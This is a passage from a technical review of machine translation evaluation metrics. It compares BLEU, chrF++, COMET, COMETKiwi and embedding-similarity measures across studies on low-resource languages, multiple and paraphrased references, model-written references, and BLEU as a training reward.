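Averaging appears to double chrF's correlation with the error-marking ratings. To test statistical robustness, Cavalin and colleagues also scored random subsets of 1, 10 and 100 sentences. As the subsets grew, the sentence averages came closer to the bootstrapped scores, but the pooled scores barely did. They concluded that a pooled score for an entire test set is about as informative as a score for one sentence, and told researchers to stop pooling.

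The size of this improvement is doubtful, because the bootstrapped scores also use the pooled formula. Redrawing sentences from one test set shifts its pooled score slightly up or down, so the average over 1,000 draws should almost equal the original score. Instead, the mean BLEU score across systems rose from 0.29 to 0.43, and the pooled and bootstrapped scores correlated at only 0.53. Weighting by length cannot explain that gap, since both versions do it. A mistake in computing the pooled scores seems more likely. A program that scored only one sentence per test set, for instance, would have produced a similar pattern. A correlation of −0.006 is also hard to reconcile with the medium and high system-level correlations that make up most of Reiter's collection.

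The sentence-averaged figures do not depend on the pooled ones, and they are respectable. On the error-marking ratings, averaged chrF came within 0.05 of BERTScore, a measure of embedding similarity, though it stayed well behind COMET. *Hy-MT3* (2026) quotes more recent results from WMT 2026, in which chrF scored 0.890 for agreement with human raters on which of two systems is better, and the best metric scored 0.924. Overlap metrics can therefore still be adequate for a rough ranking of whole systems, and averaging by sentence also shows how much scores vary from one text to the next.

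### Languages that trained metrics serve poorly

BLEU and chrF++ need only a reference translation, while trained metrics need a language model that knows the language and preferably human ratings of translations into it. This may be the best argument for using BLEU and chrF++ in most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) argues that evaluation "cannot wait" for better metrics because people are probably already using translation tools in these languages.

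In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) ranked systems for most languages with a mix of trained metrics and language-model judges. For Bhojpuri and Maasai they used chrF++ alone, because good human references were available and nobody had shown that the other metrics work for these languages. They also acknowledged that chrF++ has repeatedly correlated poorly with human judgement.

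COMET can be badly wrong for languages that its underlying model wasn't trained on. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra, 2026) compared four systems translating English into Fongbe, a language with about 2.3 million speakers that was absent from that model's training data. Qwen2.5-7B received the highest COMET score, despite having the lowest BLEU (0.53 out of 100) and chrF++ (5.3) scores. Human raters ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash first, and it had the highest BLEU and chrF++ scores, but it received the lowest COMET score.

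That example needs some caution. The raters judged only 50 sentences from three systems, and Adjovi and colleagues left Qwen out because its overlap scores were so low. For Hausa, the raters preferred GPT-4o Mini, although Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest on every automatic metric. The references, which came from text collected on the web, were also poor, and one supposedly Fongbe reference was in Chinese. An overlap metric needs no training data, but its scores are unreliable when the references are bad.

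Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide much larger and cleaner evidence in *SSA-COMET*. They collected over 63,000 human ratings of news translations into 13 African languages, with references by professional translators, and trained a new metric on some of the ratings. The table gives sentence-level rank correlations with the human ratings for three of the ten test languages, and the average for all ten. Emakhuwa is a language of Mozambique.

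| | Amharic | Wolof | Emakhuwa | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.352 | 0.476 | 0.181 | 0.374 |
| chrF++ | 0.441 | 0.572 | 0.414 | 0.486 |
| COMET-22 | 0.548 | 0.304 | 0.198 | 0.342 |
| MetricX-24 | 0.659 | 0.560 | 0.378 | 0.555 |
| SSA-COMET | 0.629 | 0.732 | 0.327 | 0.626 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 0.605 | 0.750 | 0.487 | 0.625 |

chrF++ beat COMET-22 in eight of the ten languages, often by a wide margin. Someone who had followed the advice to replace overlap metrics with COMET would have been worse off in most of them. chrF++ also beat BLEU in all ten, and *Leveraging the Cross-Domain & Cross-Linguistic Corpus for Low Resource NMT* (2025) found a similar advantage over a variant of BLEU for Bhili, a language of India. If an evaluator must use an overlap metric for such languages, chrF++ is the better choice.

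The other rows count against overlap metrics. MetricX-24 had a higher average than chrF++ without being adapted to African languages, and SSA-COMET, which was built for those languages, did better still. SSA-COMET did worse than chrF++ only on Emakhuwa, which was missing from both its ratings and its underlying language model's training text. Gemini did better than chrF++ in every language tested, including Emakhuwa. Its prompt included five rated translations as examples, and Li and colleagues report that language-model judges do significantly worse without them. The case for chrF++ is therefore strongest where a good reference exists but nobody has collected even a few ratings.

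The comparison also favors chrF++, whose true correlation is probably lower than 0.486. To clean the data, Li and colleagues removed translations with human ratings in the top fifth and chrF scores in the bottom fifth, and the reverse. Some of these ratings were presumably careless, but the filter could also remove good translations in unexpected words, like Output B, and translations that copy the reference except for a disastrous error.

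The choice of metric sometimes makes little difference. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) uses chrF++ as its main metric because neither COMET nor MetricX was trained on Esperanto ratings, and it finds similar trends across all four of its metrics.

### BLEU as a training reward

Some evidence in BLEU's favour comes from comparing chatbot answers, a task for which most researchers had considered it unsuitable. Chang and colleagues took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two models' answers to the same request and pick the better one. They had other language models write reference answers, then checked how often the answer with the higher BLEU score was the one the user had chosen.

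With five references, BLEU agreed with the users 74.2% of the time. This was close to the 76.7% and 77.6% agreement of two *reward models*, neural networks trained on large collections of human preferences to rate answers. However, always choosing the longer answer gave 65.1% agreement, so length alone was enough to achieve a good part of BLEU's improvement over guessing.

Agreement rose as Chang and colleagues increased the number of references to five, but it depended more on which model wrote them. A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave over 72% agreement. One from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, gave 60.9%, less than the length rule. One from Gemini 2.5 Pro gave only 69.5%, probably because Gemini's references were 4.5 times as long as the answers being compared. Each larger set also added a new model, and Claude was one of those added, so the gain may partly reflect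 better references.

Chang and colleagues then used BLEU to train models. For each prompt, the model sampled eight answers, BLEU scored them against a reference, and training raised the probability of the answers that scored above the group's average. This meant using BLEU to compare several sampled outputs for one prompt, which is where critics expect it to fail. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score across four benchmarks, with GPT-4.1-mini as judge, rose from 34.3 to 44.6. Training with a reward model raised it to 45.9. Random rewards raised it only to 35.3, so most of the gain from training with BLEU depended on the BLEU scores.

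Two human annotators compared 120 pairs of answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions. One judged the BLEU-trained answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%. Both were co-authors of the paper, but they did not know which model had written which answer.

Two features of the Chatbot Arena test limit how far its result applies to translation. First, all the references were model outputs, so BLEU measured how closely an answer resembled a strong language model's answer. Much of the information about quality came from that model, which is why BLEU was nearly useless when a weak model supplied the references. Second, the answers being compared also came from language models, so they may share layout and stock phrases with the references in a way that a human translator's sentence would not.

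The training results partly answer this objection. The main references came from an existing collection in which 45.2% of the answers were human-written. In a smaller experiment, one reference per prompt from that collection gave an average score of 45.3, compared with 42.4 for Claude's answers and 44.2 for five references together. Human-written references evidently did not stop the method from working, but Chang and colleagues did not test them separately. It is also unclear how much BLEU contributed, because training the 7-billion-parameter model to imitate the main references for the same number of steps gave 45.8, slightly more than the BLEU reward.

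The comparisons were also easier than many in translation. Chang and colleagues left out pairs that users had called a tie, and one answer in a pair could get a fact wrong or ignore an instruction, while two candidates from a good translation system may differ only in a verb. BLEU did poorly on mathematics, likely because equivalent expressions can be written differently, just as sentences can be reworded.

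Older attempts to train on overlap scores are another reason for caution. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) recounts how such rewards led models to produce clumsy text that scored well, and how metrics based on meaning reduced the problem. Chang and colleagues credit their better results to stronger starting models, good references and improved training methods. Their main runs made only one pass through 5,000 prompts, so they do not show whether the problem would return under longer training.

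### Uses that this view does not defend

This evidence does not justify using BLEU or chrF++ to pick the best of several good translations. The Chatbot Arena results support only rough sorting against a strong reference, and sentence-level correlations of around 0.4 or 0.5 in African languages mean that many individual scores are wrong. A text with a high score can also still contain serious errors, such as the wrong day in Output A.

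The defence also does not cover comparisons between systems that tend to word things differently, or between outputs of one model at two temperatures. Reiter's objection to using BLEU as the main evidence for a new method still applies. Kocmi and colleagues kept to that limit even for the languages where they had only chrF++. Their ranking was provisional, and human ratings were to replace it for the systems that raters assessed.

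## The case for adding references

Output B scores badly because the only reference has "postponed" where B has "put off". Some researchers see this as a fault in the test set and think overlap metrics would work well if each output could match any of the wordings a good translator might have chosen. Dreyer and Marcu make the strongest claim, that BLEU and similar metrics measure distance from the references correctly and fail only because they have too few. *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing* (Bawden, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) points out that BLEU's inventors meant it to use several references, but extra translations cost money and most test sets have just one.

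### How several references enter a score

BLEU pools the references. An n-gram earns credit if it occurs in any of them, up to the highest number of times it occurs in a single one. With $j$ running over the references, the precision becomes

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\big(\text{count}_{\text{output}}(g),\ \max_j \text{count}_{\text{reference } j}(g)\big)}{\sum_{g} \text{count}_{\text{output}}(g)}$$

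Suppose a second translator writes "Because of the storm the meeting was put off until Monday". "The" appears twice in each reference, so the maximum is still two, and an output of ten "the"s still has a precision of 2/10. Output B's precision for word pairs rises from 1/10 to 5/10. Only "because of" matched the first reference, but the second also contains "the meeting", "meeting was", "was put" and "put off".

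chrF and chrF++ usually work differently. The standard scoring program, sacreBLEU, compares the output with each reference separately and keeps the best match. The table shows the effect of the second reference on both outputs.

| | One reference | Two references |
|---|---|---|
| Output A (wrong day), BLEU | 65.8 | 65.8 |
| Output B (reworded), BLEU | 0 | 41.7 |
| Output A, chrF++ | 88.6 | 88.6 |
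| Output B, chrF++ | 31.8 | 62.9 |

The two rules give different scores when an output combines wordings from different references. "The talks were put off until Monday because of the storm" takes its opening from the first reference and its verb from the second. It scores 76.9 BLEU with pooling, but only 58.8 against the single reference that matches it better.

Extra references also shrink the penalty for sampling. In the earlier example with three equally good verbs, the average BLEU score at a temperature of 1 was 86.3. If a second reference uses "delayed", only the 10% of outputs with "moved" lose points, and the average rises to 96.6.

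However, the wrong day still costs Output A no more than before, and A still beats B under both metrics.

### Billions of references per sentence

HyTER, the metric that Dreyer and Marcu built on their phrase-by-phrase annotations, takes the idea as far as anyone has. Their program stores the wordings of each phrase once and links them into a network in which every path is a complete translation. It then finds the path closest to the output, counts the word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the output into that translation, and divides by the translation's length. An output already in the network gets a perfect score of 0. The search took under a third of a second per sentence, even with all the annotators' networks merged.

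A single annotator's network held a median of 1.5 million translations per Arabic sentence and 5.2 million per Chinese sentence. Putting the annotators' networks side by side produced the merged medians of 21 and 26 billion. When Dreyer and Marcu also let phrases from different annotators combine, the medians rose to about 210 billion and 850 billion.

They tested the metric on 82 of the sentences, each with five machine translations. Human editors had corrected every translation, and the number of edits was the measure of quality. The table gives the sentence-level correlation with the number of edits.

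| | Arabic–English | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference | 0.512 | 0.464 |
| BLEU, four references | 0.675 | 0.608 |
| HyTER | 0.643 | 0.708 |

Using four references instead of one helped BLEU a great deal. HyTER, which uses billions, did better than four-reference BLEU on Chinese but slightly worse on Arabic. The comparison probably favours HyTER, because both it and the human measure count edits. Over documents of 64 sentences, BLEU reached at least 0.96 even with one reference. More references therefore seem most useful for judging short texts, which is also what comparing sampled candidates requires.

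### Better references rather than more

A second reference helps little if both translators word things the same way. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (Freitag, Grangier and Caswell, 2020) argues that this is common. Translators tend to work phrase by phrase and keep the order of the source. The result, known as *translationese*, resembles literal machine translation, so scoring against a standard reference rewards literal output and penalizes freer, more natural output.

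To address this, Freitag and colleagues had linguists paraphrase the reference. In a trial with 100 sentences, the linguists made only minor changes, so the researchers told them to use synonyms and new sentence structures to change as much as they could without altering the meaning. The linguists then paraphrased the English–German references from WMT 2019, a test set of 1,997 sentences that 22 systems had translated. The table gives the rank correlation between each metric's scores and human ratings of whole systems for the 2018 and 2019 test sets.

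| | Original reference | Paraphrased reference |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, 2019 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| chrF, 2019 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| BLEU, 2018 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| chrF, 2018 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The gain was largest among the best systems. Human raters ranked Facebook's 2019 entry first, but its score of 43.6 BLEU with the original reference was only sixth among the raters' top seven. With the paraphrased reference, it scored 15.1, the highest of the seven.

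The scores drop so much because paraphrasing removes the easy matches. With the original reference, Facebook's output most often matched the four-token sequence ", sagte er ." (", he said."), which it did 28 times. With the paraphrases, the most frequent matches were sequences such as "Erdbeben der Stärke 7,5" ("7.5 magnitude earthquake"), which carry the content of the news.

Freitag and colleagues also compared three versions of one system, two of which used extra German text to make their output more natural. Raters preferred both of these to the plain version, but the plain version had the highest BLEU score against the original reference. With the paraphrased reference, BLEU ranked all three in the same order as the raters, but the gaps were only 0.2 points, too small to be strong evidence on their own. Unlike a longer test set, a differently worded reference can change the wording term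 $d_X - d_Y$.

These results weaken the case for simply adding more references. Freitag and colleagues commissioned a second ordinary translation, and BLEU with both translations had a correlation of 0.75, slightly below the 0.76 for the new translation alone. Adding a paraphrase of each translation left the correlation at 0.75. Nearly everything in an output that matches a paraphrase also matches an ordinary translation, so the ordinary translations largely determine the score when all four references are used. Freitag and colleagues recommended using a single paraphrased reference.

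*Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* (Zouhar and Bojar, 2024) reports a partly different result. The study used four Czech translations of the same English news texts. Three came from commercial vendors of varying quality, and the fourth came from translation scholars, who took the most care and often restructured sentences to sound natural. The table gives rank correlations with human judgements of single segments. These correlations are normally low.

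| Reference | BLEU | chrF | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-quality vendor | 0.082 | 0.090 | 0.189 |
| Best vendor | 0.109 | 0.128 | 0.191 |
| Translation scholars | 0.103 | 0.123 | 0.192 |
| Average over all four translations | 0.134 | 0.147 | 0.199 |

The scholars' restructured translations were worse references for BLEU and chrF than the best vendor's, the opposite of what Freitag and colleagues' findings would suggest. The difference is small and comes from a small dataset in one language pair. It may also depend on whether the metrics are judged over a whole test set or on single sentences. Restructuring removes matches from every system, which may do no harm over 2,000 sentences but leaves few matches for scoring a single one.

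Here, unlike in the German experiment, more references clearly helped. Zouhar and Bojar scored each output against each translation separately and averaged the results, which beat the best single reference for all three metrics in the table. A system's Czech translation of the headline "Three Scottish students named among Europe's best" scored anywhere from 10 to 100 BLEU, depending on which of 13 good references it was compared with. Its COMET score also varied, from 78 to 131 on the scale of an older version, so trained metrics are also sensitive to the choice of reference.

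### When the reference is worse than the output

All these methods assume that the reference is a good translation. For the 2023 metrics competition, professional translators marked the errors in both the Chinese–English reference and the systems' outputs. *Results of WMT23 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2023) reports that the reference averaged 4.83 penalty points per segment, against 2.10 for the best system. Eleven of the fifteen systems did better than the reference.

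A good output then loses points wherever it departs from the reference's mistakes. To measure this effect, Freitag, Mathur and colleagues built a synthetic reference by choosing the available translation with the fewest penalty points for each segment. This reduced the average penalty to 0.66. Every metric that uses a reference then agreed better with the human ratings, both for single segments and for whole systems. In English–German, where the original reference was better than any system, the same procedure barely changed agreement for single segments and had mixed effects for whole systems.

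Some of the Chinese–English improvement was inevitable because the synthetic reference consisted mostly of the outputs that the raters liked best. Those outputs matched it perfectly, so the ratings had in effect leaked into the scores. The procedure also needs human ratings of every output, and an evaluator who has those hardly needs an automatic metric. But the German comparison supports the main conclusion that a poor reference can do serious harm. As systems improve, more human references will be worse than the outputs they are used to evaluate.

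### References written by models

Paraphrasing by hand is expensive, so several groups have used models instead. Bawden and colleagues trained paraphrasing models on about 20 million sentence pairs and added up to 20 rewrites of each reference for translation from seven languages into English. With the original reference alone, BLEU's average correlation with human ratings of whole systems was 0.905. Adding five rewrites from their most varied method, which sampled them from a model, raised it to 0.929, and further rewrites did not improve it. The best metric for each language had an average correlation of 0.985.

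Bawden and colleagues looked at pairs of translations to find out why the gains were so small. The added references corrected BLEU's choice in up to 9.6% of pairs, but made a correct choice wrong in almost as many. Human paraphrases of 500 German–English references corrected the choice in 8.3% of pairs and made it wrong in 6.5%. A wider set of references gives both good and bad translations more phrases to match. They concluded that BLEU may have a built-in limit on how well it can use several references.

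Newer language models do better. *Not All Metrics Are Guilty* (Tang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5 to rewrite each WMT22 reference ten times, each time with a different instruction, such as changing the sentence structure or using more formal language. It scored each output against the original reference and the ten rewrites, and kept the highest score. The segment figures in the table are rank correlations for Chinese–English.

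| | System pairs correct, one reference | System pairs correct, with rewrites | Segments, one reference | Segments, with rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 71.5% | 77.7% | 0.145 | 0.194 |
| chrF | 75.9% | 78.5% | 0.147 | 0.191 |
| COMET | 82.8% | 83.9% | 0.356 | 0.368 |

BLEU improved most, as expected if its main weakness is that the references cover too few wordings. But COMET with one reference still performed much better than BLEU and chrF with eleven. Its correlation on single segments was nearly twice as high, which suggests that missing wordings explain only part of the gap.

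Keeping the highest score carries a risk, because one faulty reference can give a faulty output a high score. If a model rewrote the running example with "Sunday", Output A could score 100. One of the ten instructions was to change the tense, which can easily change the meaning. Tang and colleagues had another model check the rewrites, and it accepted 94.6% as having the same meaning. Removing the rejected rewrites barely changed the results, so the risk seems modest on ordinary text. Tang and colleagues warn that rewriting technical terms in fields such as medicine could cause errors.

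*Towards Multiple References Era* (2023) describes a similar method that also filters the rewrites for variety. It argues for keeping n-gram overlap metrics because several references reduce their scoring errors when test data have leaked into training, while neural metrics remain prone to these errors.

### Cost, coverage and favouritism

The most obvious objection is the amount of work. Dreyer and Marcu needed two or three annotators and 4 to 7.5 hours of work per sentence. At that rate, a test set of 2,000 sentences would take 8,000 to 15,000 hours. Ordinary extra references take much less work, and Zouhar and Bojar found that about seven give most of the benefit. For small budgets, they advise buying better references for part of the test set before buying a second reference for all of it. They also cite a 2013 study, from before neural translation, in which 100 to 200 sentences with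 six or seven references were about as informative as 3,000 sentences with one. An evaluator who has to score 50 candidates per source might prefer the smaller set.

No practical set of references covers every good wording. Dreyer and Marcu's networks contained billions of paths, yet independent human translations still differed from them, with an average of 19% of the words needing edits for Arabic and 34% for Chinese. About half of those edits were trivial, such as an optional "the" or "this" for "that". A candidate can still use a good wording that the references lack, and a system that samples 50 candidates has 50 chances to do so. Outside translation, extra references helped BLEU in Chang and colleagues' chatbot comparisons, but the results in *RECOM* suggest that even many human replies per question may not be enough.

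References written by a model may also favour systems that write like it. If GPT-5 supplies the rewrites, its own translations and those of models trained on its output will probably match more phrases than Qwen's, regardless of quality. Freitag, Mathur and colleagues warn that any practical method for making synthetic references must avoid a bias towards systems similar to those that supplied them, but they did not measure this bias. The test by Tang and colleagues was unlikely to detect it either, because the WMT22 entries predate ChatGPT. Evaluators comparing current language models can reduce the risk by taking rewrites from several models outside the comparison, or by paying linguists for a single paraphrase.

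## The case for COMET and other trained metrics

Supporters of trained metrics would rather fit a neural network to human ratings than collect more references. If raters accept "put off" for "postponed", a network trained on enough of their ratings should also score it highly. But the network's mistakes depend on its training data.

### How COMET works

*COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) builds on XLM-RoBERTa, a network that other researchers had trained to fill in hidden words in text from many languages. This network, the *encoder*, turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors, to some extent even across languages.

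COMET runs the encoder separately on the source, the output and the reference. Each layer of the encoder produces its own vector for every token. COMET takes a weighted average over the layers and then a plain average over the tokens, which leaves one vector per text: $\mathbf{s}$ for the source, $\mathbf{h}$ for the output and $\mathbf{r}$ for the reference. It then joins these vectors and some comparisons between them into one long list:

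$$\mathbf{x} = [\mathbf{h};\ \mathbf{r};\ \mathbf{h} \odot \mathbf{s};\ \mathbf{h} \odot \mathbf{r};\ |\mathbf{h} - \mathbf{s}|;\ |\mathbf{h} - \mathbf{r}|]$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies the numbers in matching positions, and the bars give the size of each difference. If $\mathbf{h}$ begins with 0.9 and 0.2 and $\mathbf{r}$ with 0.8 and 0.3, their product begins with 0.72 and 0.06 and their difference with 0.1 and 0.1. A small network called the regression layer turns the whole list into a single score $\hat{y}$. Training adjusts the regression layer and the encoder together to bring the scores close to the human ratings $y$ of $N$ example translations:

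$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2$$

Rei and colleagues trained one version of COMET on only 12,000 customer-support translations in which annotators had marked the errors. They trained another on pairs of translations, to place the better translation in each pair closer to the source and the reference. Most of the later studies use COMET-22, which was trained on ratings collected at WMT between 2017 and 2020. Its scores run roughly from 0 to 1, and many papers multiply them by 100.

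In a test on English–Chinese pairs from WMT 2019, BLEU scored the better translation higher in about 62% of cases, BERTScore in 68% and the pair-trained COMET in 72%. The comparisons were fairly easy because the organizers had dropped any pair whose ratings were within 25 points of each other on a 100-point scale. Two good candidates from one system would rarely differ by that much.

### COMETKiwi

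A bad reference can distort COMET scores as well as BLEU scores. COMETKiwi, which Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022) presented in *CometKiwi*, needs only the source and the output. It joins the two texts before encoding them, so the network can relate individual words of the output to words of the source. COMET reduces each text to one vector before comparing them.

COMETKiwi's developers first trained it on 657,000 rated translations from WMT, including the references, and then on sources and outputs alone. Some versions also learned to label each word of the output as correct or wrong. In the 2022 competition for metrics without references, COMETKiwi had an average correlation of 0.572 with human ratings of sentences, the best result for a single multilingual entry. In the developers' own tests, the correlation for their final combination of six models was 0.871 for Romanian–English but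 only 0.380 for English–Japanese. *Scaling up COMETKIWI* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) reports that a larger successor raised the correlations by up to 0.10.

### Similarity without human ratings

Vectors also allow a simpler measure that needs no ratings. An evaluator can take the vectors $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ of two texts and compute the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\lVert \mathbf{u} \rVert\, \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert}$$

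Vectors that point in the same direction score 1. Wang and colleagues compared each output with its source in this way, using LaBSE, a measure they call SentTrans, and two others. BERTScore matches each output token to the most similar reference token, and each reference token to the most similar output token. It then combines the similarities into an F-score, so "delayed" can get most of the credit when the reference has "postponed".

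| Metric | What it compares the output with | Trained on quality ratings |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, chrF++ | the reference's wording | no |
| BERTScore | the reference, token by token | no |
| LaBSE, SentTrans | the source, as whole texts | no |
| COMETKiwi | the source | yes |
| COMET | the source and the reference | yes |

Human ratings matter because a translation can be close in meaning to the reference and still be bad. "Monday" and "Sunday" occur in much the same contexts, so their vectors are probably similar. COMET starts from the same kind of vectors, but its regression layer can learn that raters heavily penalize a wrong day if the training data contain enough such errors.

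Wang and colleagues call all these measures "semantic-based", but their results for greedy English-to-Chinese translation show how far the measures can disagree. The table gives results for four of the 22 systems.

| | BLEU | COMET | COMETKiwi | LaBSE | SentTrans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 48.49 | 86.94 | 80.40 | 86.15 | 14.85 |
| NLLB-54B | 24.17 | 74.75 | 63.48 | 69.06 | 9.79 |
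| Llama-2-7B-chat | 15.39 | 64.75 | 58.58 | 77.17 | 32.93 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 16.04 | 53.04 | 57.36 | 76.19 | 41.27 |

Llama-2-70B-chat has the highest SentTrans score and the lowest COMET score. It also comes last on COMETKiwi and BERTScore and second to last on BLEU, so its SentTrans score is almost certainly wrong. Wang and colleagues mark the SentTrans scores of both Llama-2 chat models as anomalous, and the other 20 systems all have SentTrans scores between 9 and 17.

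English text in the output is a likely explanation. The two chat models also have very high scores on TER, which counts the word edits needed to turn the output into the reference. Most systems score around 100, but Llama-2-70B-chat scores 2,169. A program that splits text at spaces counts a Chinese sentence as very few words, and a stretch of English or romanized Chinese would add dozens. If the model behind SentTrans handles Chinese poorly, it would also rate English left in the output as far more similar to the English source than a correct translation.

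LaBSE makes this error less severely, but it still scores Llama-2-70B-chat seven points above NLLB-54B, even though NLLB-54B leads by almost 22 points on COMET. Measures of embedding similarity therefore need to be checked against human ratings separately, because COMET's record doesn't show that they are valid.

### Evidence on varied wording

Freitag and colleagues' WMT22 test is still the most direct evidence that trained metrics tolerate rewording. In that test, a second human translation made BLEU and chrF less reliable but hardly affected COMET-22.

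Wu, Cohen and Sennrich (2024), in *Evaluating Automatic Metrics with Incremental Machine Translation Systems*, tested metrics on many more systems without using human ratings. They collected Google Translate's output for the same 1,371 sentences every week from May 2018 to March 2024, in 12 directions between English, German, Italian and Chinese. They kept roughly one version a month, which left 56 to 63 versions per direction. They assumed that newer versions translate better, because companies usually test updates on people before release. They then counted how often each metric scored the newer of two versions higher when the two were less than a year apart.

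| | All directions | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 73.9% | 66.6% | 71.6% |
| COMETKiwi | 73.4% | 72.1% | 73.9% |
| chrF | 71.4% | 74.5% | 57.8% |
| BLEU | 68.2% | 71.7% | 57.3% |
| BERTScore | 68.0% | 65.4% | 62.2% |

Trained metrics have a clear advantage for translation from English, where BLEU and chrF do little better than guessing. The order reverses for translation into English, where chrF does best. BERTScore compares meanings through vectors but still comes last overall, behind BLEU.

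Successive versions of one product probably use similar wording, and Callison-Burch and colleagues accepted BLEU for this kind of comparison. The small overall gap between COMET-22 and chrF may therefore understate the advantage of trained metrics when wording varies more. The test also depends on the assumption about newer versions, which Wu and colleagues admit might not always hold. If Google used automatic scores to decide which updates to release, the test would favour metrics similar to the ones it used.

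COMET tolerates rewording but still depends on the reference. In *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) took 6,902 good translations and replaced either the source or the reference with one from an unrelated example. Replacing the source lowered the average score only from 0.882 to 0.840, even though the output was no longer a translation of the source COMET received. Replacing the reference lowered it to 0.446, a drop more than ten times as large. This fits COMET's design, which leaves the source vector itself out of the combined list because its developers found that adding it brought almost no benefit.

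Gain and colleagues give the sentence "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected" as an example of the harm this can do. The proposal could be either man's. If the reference translation makes it Mohan's, a reference-based metric may penalize an output that keeps the ambiguity or makes it Ravi's. Newer trained metrics use the source more. Replacing the reference hurt XCOMET-XXL 1.50 times as much as replacing the source, and MetricX-24 1.34 times as much. For translation out of English, the two changes hurt MetricX-24 about equally.

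This experiment shows that COMET's score depends mostly on whether the output means the same thing as the reference. It does not show that COMET penalizes synonyms, because swapping in an unrelated reference is a far more drastic change than rewording the original one. A sampled candidate can safely use different wording from the reference, but it may lose points if it reflects a different interpretation of the source than the reference translator's.

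### Wrong numbers and names

Amrhein and Sennrich looked for COMET's blind spots by letting it choose among sampled translations. They used minimum Bayes risk decoding, which needs no reference. A system samples a set $C$ of candidates for a source $x$, and a metric $u$ scores every candidate $h$ with each candidate $h'$ in turn standing in for the reference. The system then delivers the candidate with the highest average:

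$$h^* = \underset{h \in C}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{h' \in C} u(x, h, h')$$

If eight of ten candidates have "Monday" and two have "Sunday", a "Monday" candidate will usually score highest, because it has the same day as most of the others. This works only if the metric lowers the score enough when the days differ.

In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2022), Amrhein and Sennrich sampled 100 translations for each of about 1,000 German and 1,000 English sentences. Some of the translations they selected with COMET had wrong facts even when most of the samples had them right. One gave 1980 as the year a musician left a band, where the source had 1970. Another changed the Algerian president's name from Tebboune to Tebboene.

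They measured how common this was by comparing the numbers in each chosen translation with those in the source, and the personal names with those in a human reference. The table gives F-scores, where 100 is a perfect match. It includes beam search, the usual way of looking for the most probable translation, for comparison.

| How the system chose its translation | Numbers, German–English | Numbers, English–German | Names, German–English | Names, English–German |
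|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| COMET, 2020 version | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| COMET, 2021 version | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 |
| COMET, 2020 version retrained | 92.7 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 60.5 |

An automatic count treats "15:00" for "3 pm" as an error, so Amrhein and Sennrich checked the number mismatches by hand. They found real errors in 4.6% of the numbers when chrF++ was used to choose the translation, 7.2% with the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% with the 2021 version.

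Then they altered one detail at a time in a human translation and measured the drop in its average COMET score against the 100 samples. Changing a number lowered the score by 0.037 on average, changing a name by 0.068, and changing an ordinary noun by 0.232. Swapping the whole translation for a second human one moved the score up or down by an average of 0.111. Some of that movement may reflect real differences in quality. But it is three times the drop for a wrong number, so when candidates differ in several ways, differences in wording can easily outweigh an error like "Sunday".

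The finding is consistent with COMET's good results on DEMETR, because the two translations there differed only in the added mistake, so even a tiny penalty was enough to pass. Sampled candidates usually differ in more than one respect, so other differences could outweigh a penalty that small.

Part of the problem is that COMET was trained with human references but was used here with noisy samples in their place. When Amrhein and Sennrich replaced the samples with two human translations, the penalty for a changed number rose to 0.068. The penalty for a changed noun also rose, to 0.360, so the imbalance remained.

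They also tried to repair COMET by adding about 61,000 examples, with planted errors and lowered ratings, to its roughly 640,000 training examples. This improved its choices, as the last row of the table shows, but in every column at least one overlap metric still did better. These results are all for early versions of COMET and German–English translation, so the exact figures may not apply to current metrics.

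### Empty output, wrong languages and software versions

COMET is weak on text in the wrong language, as ACES showed, and also on empty output, which overlap metrics score 0. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) scored a commercial system's Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese translations of the same English texts as if each set were in one of the other languages.

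| Output scored by COMET-22 | Russian wanted | Ukrainian wanted | Chinese wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian translation | 0.853 | 0.807 | 0.655 |
| Ukrainian translation | 0.797 | 0.832 | 0.644 |
| Chinese translation | 0.536 | 0.540 | 0.862 |
| Unrelated sentence in the right language | 0.463 | 0.472 | 0.435 |
| Empty line | 0.316 | 0.329 | 0.391 |

COMET's score drops by only 0.025 when a translation is in Russian instead of the requested Ukrainian, though a reader would consider it a complete failure. COMETKiwi is even less likely to detect the error because it has no reference to show which language the user wanted. This matters for sampling because language models sometimes switch languages, especially at high temperatures.

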